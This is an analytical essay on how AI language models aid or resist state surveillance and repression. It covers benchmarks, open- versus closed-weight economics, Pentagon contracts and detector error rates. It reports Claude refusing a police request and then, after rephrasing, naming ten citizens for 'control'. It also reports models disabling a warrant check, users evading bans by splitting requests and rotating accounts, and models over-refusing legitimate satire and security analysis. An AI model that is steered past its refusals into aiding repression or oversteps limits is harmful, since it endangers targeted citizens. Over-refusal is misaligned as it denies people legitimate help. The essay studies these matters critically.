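Other researchers have asked models to judge repression rather than help with it. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) generated 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translations brought the total to 1,152 across eight languages. Eleven models gave their opinions, and GPT-4.1 rated each written answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

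The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil rights, and accepted more restrictions after a natural disaster than during civil unrest. Most also endorsed restrictions more strongly in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The most extreme case was the old GPT-3.5, whose average score rose from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. A model that answers cautiously when tested in English may therefore be more accommodating to an official who writes in another language, though nobody has shown that these answers predict what a model will help with.

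*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies, tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States. All of them gave many authoritarian answers to questionnaires that psychologists use on people, but far fewer in realistic tasks.

Both groups of researchers found that a short instruction changes a model's outlook considerably. Samway and colleagues told models to be staunch defenders either of individual rights or of government authority, and the ratings differed substantially between the two. In the tests for *AuAu*, an authoritarian system prompt (a standing instruction from whoever deploys the model) made 15 of the 17 models more authoritarian. A police force that sets up its own system writes that prompt itself. The Chinese operators who told Claude to act as an analyst serving the government did much the same. Such an instruction takes a minute to write,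 whereas a security service spends years selecting and training loyal officers.

### Ten names

Anthropic's September threat report describes three linked accounts that Chinese local security bodies or people connected with them used for "stability maintenance", the Chinese Communist Party's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. In one case, linked to a police academy student, Claude refused to process a weekly stability maintenance report. After the user rephrased the request, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The guidance assigned people to categories that included intercepting them before they could petition the authorities, summoning them for coercive "talks", and closely monitoring their movements and communications.

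In another of the three cases, Claude complied through many sessions and no safeguard intervened. A local state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for its daily briefings. The manual included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst, so staff did not have to write their own. Claude refused more often when requests were openly harmful, turning down nine out of ten direct requests from the Iranian user who split malware projects into pieces.

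A human clerk who refuses at first may later give in, but his supervisor has to spend time pressuring him, and the clerk will remember it. Sending a model the same 5,000-token request again costs a twentieth of a cent at GPT-6 Luna's price. If the model refused 90% of such requests at random, an officer would need ten attempts on average, which would cost half a cent. Some refusals are stable enough that no number of attempts will overcome them, but the case of the ten names shows that a model that refuses once may not keep refusing for long.

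Repeated attempts do leave a record that the provider can see. Anthropic banned these accounts and published what they had been used for, much as a clerk might have told a reporter. Anthropic does not say whether the police acted against the ten people.

### Should a model judge its user's purpose?

Hall sets out both sides of this question. Some people argue that because models do more and more of society's work, developers must give them values that keep them from becoming tools of repression. Others see AI as an ordinary technology whose users are responsible for what they do with it. They argue that in a democracy, voters, legislators and courts decide what officials may do, and that a private company overrules elected officials when it trains its model to refuse them. When Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary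 Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

A model also has little information about the situation it is working in. An official who asks for help with "citizen engagement scoring" may want to improve a public service or to punish people for attending protests. DOGE's question about DEI would be harmless if a librarian used it to build a catalogue, but it became unconstitutional because of what the government did with the answers.

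Hall thinks both sides are partly right. His code tests show that models fail to recognise what they are helping to build, even when their developers' published rules require them to. He wants developers to fix this failure first, and to let laws, regulators and contracts determine what a model should do once it recognises a repressive system.

The law could supply the standard. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before a government gives AI agents its powers, someone must verify that the agents will obey the law even when officials tell them not to. This standard answers much of the objection about private companies, because legislatures make the law and courts interpret it. It might also have stopped Claude from switching off the warrant check in Mali.

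An AI agent that obeys the law doesn't protect people when the law itself is used to repress them. An agent that applied China's Ethnic Unity Law might report Mongolian parents for complaining about their children's schools. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even when an illegitimate authority imposed the rule, the rule is deeply unjust or absurd, or there is good reason for an exception. They regard this as a failure of moral reasoning. A model can refuse to help people hide from surveillance because a rule forbids it, just as it can refuse to help break a rule that protects people from surveillance.

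Refusing too much also causes practical problems. A Live in the Future blog post describes an example from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff used GLM 5.2 on their own machines instead. The post also argues from Hall's leaderboard that the most capable models have become paralysed, since Claude Fable 5 "refuses 91% of requests." But the leaderboard's scenarios are all meant to be harmful, so refusing them is not evidence of paralysis.

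Refusals can also hinder people who criticise governments. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). It asked ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to write satirical poems and protest flyers about governments and their leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where criticising the authorities can be a crime, and 14% of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

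The requests came from Australia and mostly went to servers in the United States, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply to them. Suzor, a member of the board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that nobody knows why the gap exists. Biased training data or clumsy safety measures could produce it without any deliberate censorship. The models' own explanations are unreliable, since some cited a policy against criticising any world leader, then criticised the leader of a free country when asked.

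The board also asked the models for opinions. Those that answered were more likely to advise against protesting when the government was repressive, usually because of the danger to the user. That may be sensible advice for each person who asks, but protests are safer when many people attend.

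## Open-weight and closed-weight models compared

If Anthropic or OpenAI closes a police force's account, the force can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The force has to buy and maintain those computers, and the model may perform worse, but no company can see the force's requests or cut off its access.

### What changes when the user runs the model

| | Closed-weight model from a provider | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
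|---|---|---|
| Price and hardware | A charge per token and no equipment to buy | Computers, electricity and someone to maintain them |
| Capability | The best available | Somewhat behind, which matters for some tasks only |
| Logging | The provider can keep every request | The user decides what to keep |
| Detection | The provider can search requests and link accounts | No outsider sees the requests |
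| Cut-off | The provider can close the account | Nobody can recall a downloaded copy |
| Removing refusals | The user can only rephrase or split up requests | The user can train the model to stop refusing |
| Secrecy of the data fed in | The data goes to another company | The data can stay on a machine with no internet connection |
| Who can change the terms | The provider, sometimes under government pressure | In practice, nobody but the user |

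Many people rent an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. These companies can log requests and close accounts, just as OpenAI can, but a customer banned by one can use the same model through another the same day.

Owning the hardware need not cost a government much more than paying by the token. Suppose a server costs $300,000, lasts four years and processes 20,000 tokens a second. The imaginary country of ten million adults produces about 312,000 tokens a second, so it would need 16 servers. These would cost $1.2 million a year, plus perhaps $150,000 for electricity. The total, very roughly $1.35 million, is close to the $1 million a year that OpenAI would charge for GPT-6 Luna, and far less than the $50 million for officers to check the people flagged. An employer with 500 staff would need only a desktop computer. With a graphics card that processes 1,000 tokens a second, it could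 read everything they write in a day in 22 minutes.

The capability gap hardly affects reading, which models have done well enough for years. It matters more in programming, where the newest models are much better than their predecessors. The consultant in Mali used Claude, a closed-weight model, to write the surveillance platform and local open-weight models to run it.

A user who has a model's parameters can remove its refusals by training it further on examples in which it answers harmful requests in full. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning after release can weaken a model's protections, and that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if those protections fail, as with DeepSeek-R1. But much surveillance work doesn't require removing refusals. Sorting posts by political leaning looks like market research, and Claude did it for S2T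 without fine-tuning.

Secrecy may be the main reason for an intelligence agency to use a local model, because an agency that sends intercepted calls to a foreign company shows that company whom it is watching.

### What another release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed-weight models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. For a provincial police force that holds residents' messages and wants to find the government's critics, the steps might go like this:

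1. Specify the threat. The police have the messages and can make arrests, but they lack readers.
2. Estimate the risk without open-weight models. The police could use keyword filters, train a classifier, or use a closed-weight model and hide their purpose.
3. List the existing defences. These include encryption, courts, officers who leak, and the provider's refusals and bans.
4. Look for evidence of added harm. An open-weight model removes the provider's defences but leaves the others in place.
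5. Ask how hard the added harm is to prevent. Nobody can withdraw the model once the police have a copy.
6. State the uncertainties. If providers rarely catch such users, residents lose little when the police switch to a local model.

How much an open-weight release helps the police also depends on which models they already have. If there were no open-weight models, the first adequate one would let the police use AI without any provider's oversight. But the police can already choose among many, so another of similar quality adds almost nothing. Each developer can therefore truthfully argue that its own release makes little difference, even if all the releases together have made a large difference.

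The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* compares each release with what is already available. It treats the added risk as minimal if a model only matches abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, and recommends the most intensive testing for models that surpass the best closed-weight ones. That approach could miss the risk from a model that is mediocre in general but the first to read Uyghur or Tibetan well. Such a model would greatly help police surveillance in Xinjiang, because existing commercial models are poor at those languages.

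Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to determine the marginal risk of open-weight models in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Research on surveillance has the same gap, since even Hussain and Vincent did not compare ChatGPT with a web search.

### A propagandist's choice

A provider that monitors its users can deter them only as far as switching to another model is costly. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked this out for a propagandist who needs large numbers of short social media posts. A model drafts the posts, and a worker reviews them and keeps the usable ones. The closed-weight model produces more usable drafts, but its provider sometimes detects the propagandist, who then has to spend time opening a new account. If both models cost the same to run, he saves money by using the closed-weight model as long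 as

P × λ < (w / (α × L) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

The left side is the expected cost of monitoring per draft. λ is the chance that the provider detects misuse from any one draft, and P is what each detection costs the propagandist. On the right, w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a worker can write in an hour, and α is how many times faster reviewing is than writing. Reviewing one draft therefore costs w / (α × L) in labour, and having the model write it costs IC. The shares of usable drafts are p₁ for the closed-weight model and p₂ for the open-weight one.

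Musser took wages and output mainly from press reports about Russian propaganda operations. At the middle of his ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour, writes 15 posts an hour and reviews drafts six times as fast as he writes posts. Reviewing a draft then costs about six cents, and generating it costs about one cent. Opening a new account takes an hour and a quarter, or $6.84 in wages. If 75% of the closed-weight model's drafts are usable, compared with 70% of the open-weight model's, the closed-weight model saves about half a cent per draft. The propagandist should therefore switch to the open-weight model if the closed-weight model's provider catches him more often than about once in 1,350 drafts.

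A propagandist with no open-weight model to switch to would go back to having people write the posts only if the provider detected misuse in at least about 4% of drafts. Musser estimates that ideal monitoring could cost such a propagandist up to about $3.5 million over a campaign of ten million posts. With an open-weight model 90% as good to fall back on, the cost would be less than $250,000. The paper also gives a figure of $740,000 for the 75% and 70% models, but its formula gives less than $100,000 with Musser's average values.

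These prices are out of date. In 2023, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of GPT-4 output, 120 times its September 2026 price for GPT-6 Luna. But the result barely depends on token prices, because most of the cost was already the worker's time.

Musser also compared fixed costs. If fine-tuning an open-weight model for $600 makes it as good as a closed-weight one whose provider detects misuse in one of every 1,000 drafts, the fine-tuning pays for itself after about 130,000 posts. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million pays for itself only after roughly 410 million posts. He concluded that governments had little reason to train their own propaganda models unless the available ones were very poor at the task. That exception applies to the Beijing laboratory's minority-language models and Unit 8200's model of spoken Arabic.

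### From propaganda to surveillance

In Musser's model, a worker reviews every draft, while officers in a surveillance programme check only the people a model flags. A weaker model adds to the programme's costs mainly by raising more false alarms. If an open-weight model flagged 11,000 adults a day in the imaginary country instead of 10,000, the government would need 250 more officers, at a total cost of $5 million a year. That is ten times the price difference between GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek for the same reading, so a government running a large programme has good reason to prefer the better model.

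But detection does far more harm to a security service than to a propagandist, who loses only an hour or two. The service loses a system that its officers use every day, and the provider may publish the service's targets and warn other companies. The service's requests are also easier to recognise, because it sends the instruction to look for critics with every batch of messages. A government that wants secrecy might pay $5 million a year for a system that no provider can see or switch off.

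Someone who wants to compile a file on one person sends few requests, so the provider of a closed-weight model has little chance of noticing. Opening an account also takes less effort than setting up a local model. Musser likewise found that monitored models would suit very small campaigns best.

### What users do when providers intervene

Anthropic's cases suggest that replacing an account is easy. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Opening the 28 extra accounts would have taken him about 35 hours if each took as long as Musser assumed. The Iranian user who split malware projects into harmless-looking pieces had free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. In another case, criminals spent about three weeks attacking companies with a key stolen from a different company, which made their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

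Providers can make it riskier to move from one closed-weight model to another by sharing tips. Anthropic, for example, found a Kenyan propaganda account after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service. Such tips do not help against a model running on the user's own machine.

Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Sabin that the company had seen users move to open-weight models when its safeguards or bans caused too much friction. Musser's formula predicts this switch. Klein gave no numbers on how often it happens.

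Mali's surveillance platform is a clearer case. It kept running on local models after the ban, which ended only Claude's help with further engineering. The intelligence service may struggle to add features or fix faults unless it finds another capable model or programmer.

The Chinese official whose status reports OpenAI read used ChatGPT to edit them, even though police teams in the same province ran DeepSeek and Qwen locally. A local model could probably have edited the reports without revealing anything to OpenAI. Musser had suggested that propagandists might stay with a convenient service even when another model would be cheaper, noting that they were slow to adopt deepfakes when the tools were awkward to use. Monitoring can therefore still catch careless users who have an adequate model of their own.

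These cases can't show which kind of model security services use more. Suppose 90 of 100 police units run open-weight models locally, the other ten use Claude or ChatGPT, and the providers catch five of those ten. All five published cases would then involve closed-weight models, even though most units used open-weight ones. Outsiders know about the local models in Mali and the Chinese province only because somebody there also used an American service. For the rest, they depend on leaks, procurement records and officers willing to talk to reporters.

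### When the provider works for the government

Providers also sell to security services. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed in 2025 to develop AI prototypes for the US military. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

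Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute using the later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. On 6 March, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

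The two sides were arguing about surveillance that may well be legal. Federal agencies could use a model available for any lawful use to search the personal data they buy from brokers. Anthropic's prohibition would have barred some uses that the law allows.

The courts have disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a separate case under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions the military considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law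 does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The September ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, although Lin's decision also remained in effect. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

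If a provider's power to alter its model counts as a security risk, a military has a reason to run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no provider can alter it. The model's developer also could not object to how the military used it.

### OpenAI's contract

The Pentagon found another supplier in OpenAI, which reached an agreement with it on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes contract language that allows the military to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but also sets out three red lines. These rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit.

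OpenAI's original contract with the Pentagon restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information", but this did not prevent the use of data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After widespread criticism, the two parties amended the contract on 2 March. Under the amended contract, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S ...", and the ban explicitly covers purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

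OpenAI has some means of enforcing these terms. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of their safeguards, assigns staff with security clearances to the project, and can end the contract if the government breaks it. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once a government has a copy.

But the wording leaves gaps. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* asks how a ban on "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance applies to Americans whose information turns up incidentally in a large dataset. An analyst who searches a bulk collection for foreigners' messages may also read their conversations with Americans. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's confused public statements had raised further doubts about how willing the company was to do what the government wanted. The work takes place on classified networks,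 so outsiders cannot check whether either side keeps its promises.

Biddle obtained a version of the contract through a public records lawsuit. It included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was a draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused.

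The military has since gained wider access to OpenAI's products. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) had announced plans to put ChatGPT on a Pentagon platform used by 3 million military and civilian staff. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that on 31 August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work.

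### Everyone who isn't American

Both companies' restrictions on surveillance protect Americans but, as Irion (2026) points out in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, leave the rest of the world exposed. American law makes the same distinction. The Fourth Amendment protects domestic communications, while Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 authorise intercepting foreigners' communications abroad. OpenAI's contract requires the military to comply with the executive order when it handles private information for intelligence, but this gives a journalist in Berlin, for example, little protection.

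Anthropic's ordinary usage policy forbids surveillance and profiling without consent, whatever the target's nationality, and the company banned the Malian consultant for violating it. For the US military, the only surveillance the company insisted on banning was mass surveillance of Americans. The protection a person gets from restrictions on a closed-weight model can therefore depend on which government is using it.

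Irion expects contract terms to fail and argues that only restraints built into the model would reliably deter its users. Hall's tests give some reason to doubt that those restraints would be reliable, since models that refused explicit requests to help with repression still wrote code for it. Irion also calls for binding international rules and wants the European Union to insist that the United States give Europeans' data the same safeguards as Americans'. Without such rules, a provider has little commercial reason to protect foreigners from its own government.

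### Providers as watchers

A provider can catch secret police using its closed-weight model only because it can examine its customers' conversations, and it can examine a dissident's just as easily. An exile who uses such a model to translate witness statements gives the provider the witnesses' names. A court may order the company to hand them over, or a hacker may steal them. Anthropic shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", and users have to trust the company to judge when that is.

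Monitoring can also flag the wrong people. A reporter who compiles files on abusive police officers may look much like an officer doing the same to reporters. A provider that investigates carefully can probably tell them apart, but an automatic filter may not.

Bans by country also affect both governments and their opponents. When Anthropic closed the two Iranian units' accounts, it cited its policy on supported regions, among other rules. The same policy shuts out Iranians who oppose their government. These opponents can break the rules and risk losing their accounts, but a state unit can replace its tools more easily.

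### What open-weight models offer people at risk

A newspaper that obtains a leaked police database can search it with an open-weight model on a computer that has never been online. No provider learns that the newspaper has the files or receives the reporters' questions, so a government cannot get them from a provider. Exiles can also translate testimony or sort threatening messages this way. Users still have to protect the computer, since police can seize it and spyware can read its screen.

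Open-weight models also keep working when a provider refuses, as Hugging Face's staff found after the attack on their company. A human rights group that studies torture reports or surveillance code could face similar refusals.

Auditors gain the most from access to the parameters. Karvonen and Marks needed this access to suppress bias in hiring models. An auditor can also keep an exact copy of an open-weight model and repeat a test years later, when the provider of a closed-weight model may have changed or retired it. Kapoor and colleagues list transparency, competition, innovation and a wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open-weight models.

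These benefits to dissidents and reporters are less well documented than the abuses, partly because outsiders can't see use on local machines, whether by journalists or police. The benefits are also unequal. A model that reads Uyghur badly is of little use to a Uyghur exile, who, unlike the Chinese government, can't finance a better one.

### Which users the difference affects

A well-funded state can usually get what it wants from either kind of model. Unit 8200 trained its own model when it could not install OpenAI's. Chinese police run open-weight models, and the Pentagon replaced one closed-weight supplier with another within days. A local model gives such a state more secrecy and control, but the evidence doesn't show that this leads the state to read more of its people's messages. In a democracy, a closed-weight model has one modest advantage for the public. Anthropic's refusal forced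 a public argument about surveillance, and OpenAI then tightened its contract.

The difference between open-weight and closed-weight models matters most to a poorer state while it is building a system. Mali's intelligence service apparently needed Claude for the engineering but not for the daily reading. This gives the provider of a closed-weight model a chance to stop a project early, though Anthropic acted too late in this case. That chance will shrink as open-weight models get better at programming. If they stay about a year behind the leading models, a consultant could do similar work in 2027 without using an American service.

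There is little evidence about companies. Either kind of model is cheap enough for an employer to use to search staff messages, and a closed-weight provider may not recognise the search as abuse, because checking company email for leaks or fraud is an ordinary business task. The secrecy of an open-weight model may matter more if employees sue. A closed-weight provider might still have the employer's instructions when a court asks for them, while an employer that runs an open-weight model itself can delete them, though that may be a crime once it expects a lawsuit.

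Refusals and bans probably restrain private individuals more than states. A stalker may lack both the skill to set up a local model and the patience to split a request into harmless pieces, and may give up after the first refusal. Nobody has measured how often this happens. But a stalker with one graphics card and some technical knowledge could search the million words of messages in the earlier example in about 22 minutes, without any company knowing.

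## Errors, enforcement and the limits of cheap repression

A government that uses AI to read everyone's messages gets a list of suspects. Critics of the cost argument reply that most people on the list will be wrongly flagged, and that acting against them can cost the government more than it saved on reading.

### Why most of the people flagged are innocent

If 1,000 of the country's ten million adults are organising protests, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 900 organisers and 99,990 other people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are organisers, is 0.9%. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else and still found 90% of organisers, it would flag 9,999 other people and its precision would be 8.3%.

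The formula is a simpler version of the one for anonymous accounts:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of the population who are organisers; R is recall, the share of organisers the detector flags; and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags. If one person in 10,000 is an organiser, false alarms outnumber correctly flagged organisers unless the detector wrongly flags fewer than about one in 11,000 other people. No test of a language model on political speech comes close to showing an error rate that low.

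Police can avoid much of this problem by searching a smaller group. If 500 of the organisers belong to a railway union with 10,000 members, the first detector flags 450 organisers and 95 other members, a precision of 83%. False alarms therefore hinder a government most when it does not know which group to search. Most of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI caught began with a group the government already distrusted, such as Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

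### Choosing a threshold

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that such errors put rulers in a permanent dilemma. A detector with a low threshold flags innocent people, who become angry, while one with a high threshold misses real opponents.

The table shows the trade-off for the first detector above when only the threshold changes, assuming that organisers' scores and other people's scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

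| False-alarm rate | Organisers flagged | Other people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 999,900 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 698 | 9,999 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 456 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 256 | 100 | 72% |

Real scores rarely follow a bell curve this far from the average, so the lower rows are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a government with modest aims faces a milder dilemma. If it settles for catching the 256 most obvious organisers, it flags only 100 other people.

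Anastasopoulos and Lian predict that governments will swing between the two errors, which they call "threshold whiplash". Chinese local officials, whose superiors judge them on stability, flag people broadly. When the public reacts, Beijing loosens the rules. Their main example is the health code, an app that rated everyone green, yellow or red during the covid pandemic and controlled who could travel or leave home. It quarantined some people by mistake, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Protests against covid restrictions spread in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation since the pandemic began. The authorities still detained some of the protesters.

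This is a weak test of the theory because the health code rated people's risk of infection, not their politics, and a struggling economy also pushed Beijing to change course. One episode even counts against the theory. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian count this as a failure because it exposed the system as a political tool. But the officials knew whom they wanted to stop, and they did not need to send police to each depositor's door.

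The two researchers conclude that better AI can't remove the trade-off, and they are right that every threshold produces some errors. But a better model can make the trade-off much less severe. The second detector finds as many organisers as the first while flagging 90,000 fewer people who aren't organisers. A government can do a great deal of harm without the perfect police state that the researchers call "mathematically out of reach".

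### What frightened people write

A detector also needs evidence that reflects what people really think and do. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for pretending in public to hold views one doesn't. Where criticism is dangerous, people praise the leader or leave their phones at home, which adds to the "authoritarian data problem" that the activist Law described. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

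Officials manipulate the records too. They report fewer incidents when the central government demands stability and find more threats when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software overstate its accuracy. A language model can turn the records into a fluent, confident report that a ruler may trust more than the untidy files behind it.

Reading private messages solves part of the problem, because people tell their friends things they would never post. This works only while they think nobody else is reading. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020), a study of digital surveillance in China, notes that rulers therefore have a reason to keep repression quiet. They can publicise a few cases as a warning and hide how the police found the culprits. But as a government frightens more people, it will learn less from their messages.

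### Why some governments can live with false alarms

Governments can also run a second model on everyone the first one flagged. If the second model has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it keeps 810 organisers and about 1,000 other people, which raises the share of flagged people who are organisers from 0.9% to 45%. A third check leaves 729 organisers and ten others. At 1.1 cents a person, the price of a dossier in the Malian example, the second round would cost about $1,100.

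Models' mistakes are seldom independent, though. If one model misreads a railwayman's jokes about sabotage as a threat, another model given the same jokes will probably do the same. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different companies' models often share wrong answers. If the second model clears only half of the innocent people, precision rises to 1.6%. New evidence, such as phone records showing who went to the organisers' meetings, should help more than another reading of the old messages.

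Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that human checks create a backlog, but whether they do depends on how often new lists arrive. If checking each person takes two hours, about 100 officers could check everyone on the first detector's list within a year, for $2 million in pay. The work would require the 25,000 officers calculated earlier only if a new list of that size arrived every day.

A regime that rules by fear may not bother to check whether the people it flags are organisers. Low precision wastes police time, but it does not necessarily weaken deterrence. The first detector flags 90% of organisers and 1% of everyone else, so a person who starts organising raises her risk of being flagged from 1% to 90%. Anyone who knew these rates would have good reason not to organise, even though 99% of the people the police question would be innocent.

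Most people do not know the error rates. People who see the police take away a neighbour who had done nothing may conclude that obeying will not protect them. Xu writes that stable dictatorships rarely rely on indiscriminate repression, because it can provoke mass protest, damage the economy, bring sanctions and split the ruling elite. It also deters people less well than punishing actual opponents. So false alarms do some harm to most governments, though less if the punishment is a warning than if it is prison.

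Some armed forces tolerate errors even when the punishment is death. Sania and colleagues find that human oversight fails when the people using a system do not take that oversight seriously. One of their six cases is Lavender, an Israeli system for marking suspected militants in Gaza. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants.

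### Arrests still need officers

If each arrest and interrogation takes 40 hours of police work, arresting the 900 organisers on the first list would occupy 18 officers for a year. Arresting everyone on the list would occupy about 2,000 officers for a year, and the government would need somewhere to hold 100,890 people. A shortage of officers protects the organisers only if the police can't tell them from the other 99% of people on the list, or if there are far more than 1,000 organisers.

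In Iran, the government installed street cameras with AI software to detect women who broke its dress code, and women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The cameras could identify protesters but could not disperse them. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

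Software usually alerts officers, who then act, as in China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that the central government approved in 2001. When a blacklisted petitioner books a train to Beijing, the system notifies the police in his home town, who send officers to stop him. Chinese police who used AI against critics abroad also still employed hundreds of operators.

Governments can punish people without arresting them. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela had the names of several million voters who had signed petitions to remove him from office, and it distributed them across the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Research that Xu cites found that the earnings of voters identified as opponents fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Officials already decided on jobs, contracts and permits, so they only had to look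 up a name. The list also misidentified few people, since the voters had declared their opposition themselves. A language model could produce a similar list of people who had never signed anything.

### What earlier surveillance did in China

None of the main studies of how surveillance technology affects repression covers language models. Two of the best are about Chinese police systems from before 2020.

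For *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched about three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had awarded to face-recognition companies. They compared the timing of these contracts with that of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a unit for how much a quantity typically varies), its police bought 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter.

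It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used thunder and rain, which police can't control and which affect whether people turn out when there is unrest elsewhere in China. The effect of favourable weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller where police had one standard deviation more AI, and about half as large where they had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras.

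Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by agencies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that the software mattered because it let police use footage they could not have watched themselves. The same reasoning should apply to a language model and an archive of intercepted messages. The effect may differ in size, since a camera catches people already in the street, and a model that reads messages may find them days earlier. The estimate is also imprecise. In two of the four versions of the main test, it meets only the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance.

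Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is rare direct evidence that AI replaces some police labour. The researchers caution that their results do not mean AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Xu studied how local governments spent their money once the Golden Shield was in place. In his theory, a ruler can buy off discontented people with welfare and public services, which is expensive because everyone receives them, or identify the most determined opponents and lock them up. Better surveillance makes the second option cheaper.

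The first phase of the project gave police population databases, identity checks at hotels and railway stations, and keyword searches of the internet. About 40 prefectures had completed it by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compares counties in the two groups before and after 2005 and estimates that surveillance raised spending on police, prosecutors and courts by about 4% to 12%. The central government paid for most of the system itself, so local governments were mainly paying to act on the information it produced.

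Counties in the early prefectures spent about 29 million yuan more on security than they otherwise would have, and about 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Their welfare budgets still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. So these governments spent more on repression once information became cheaper.

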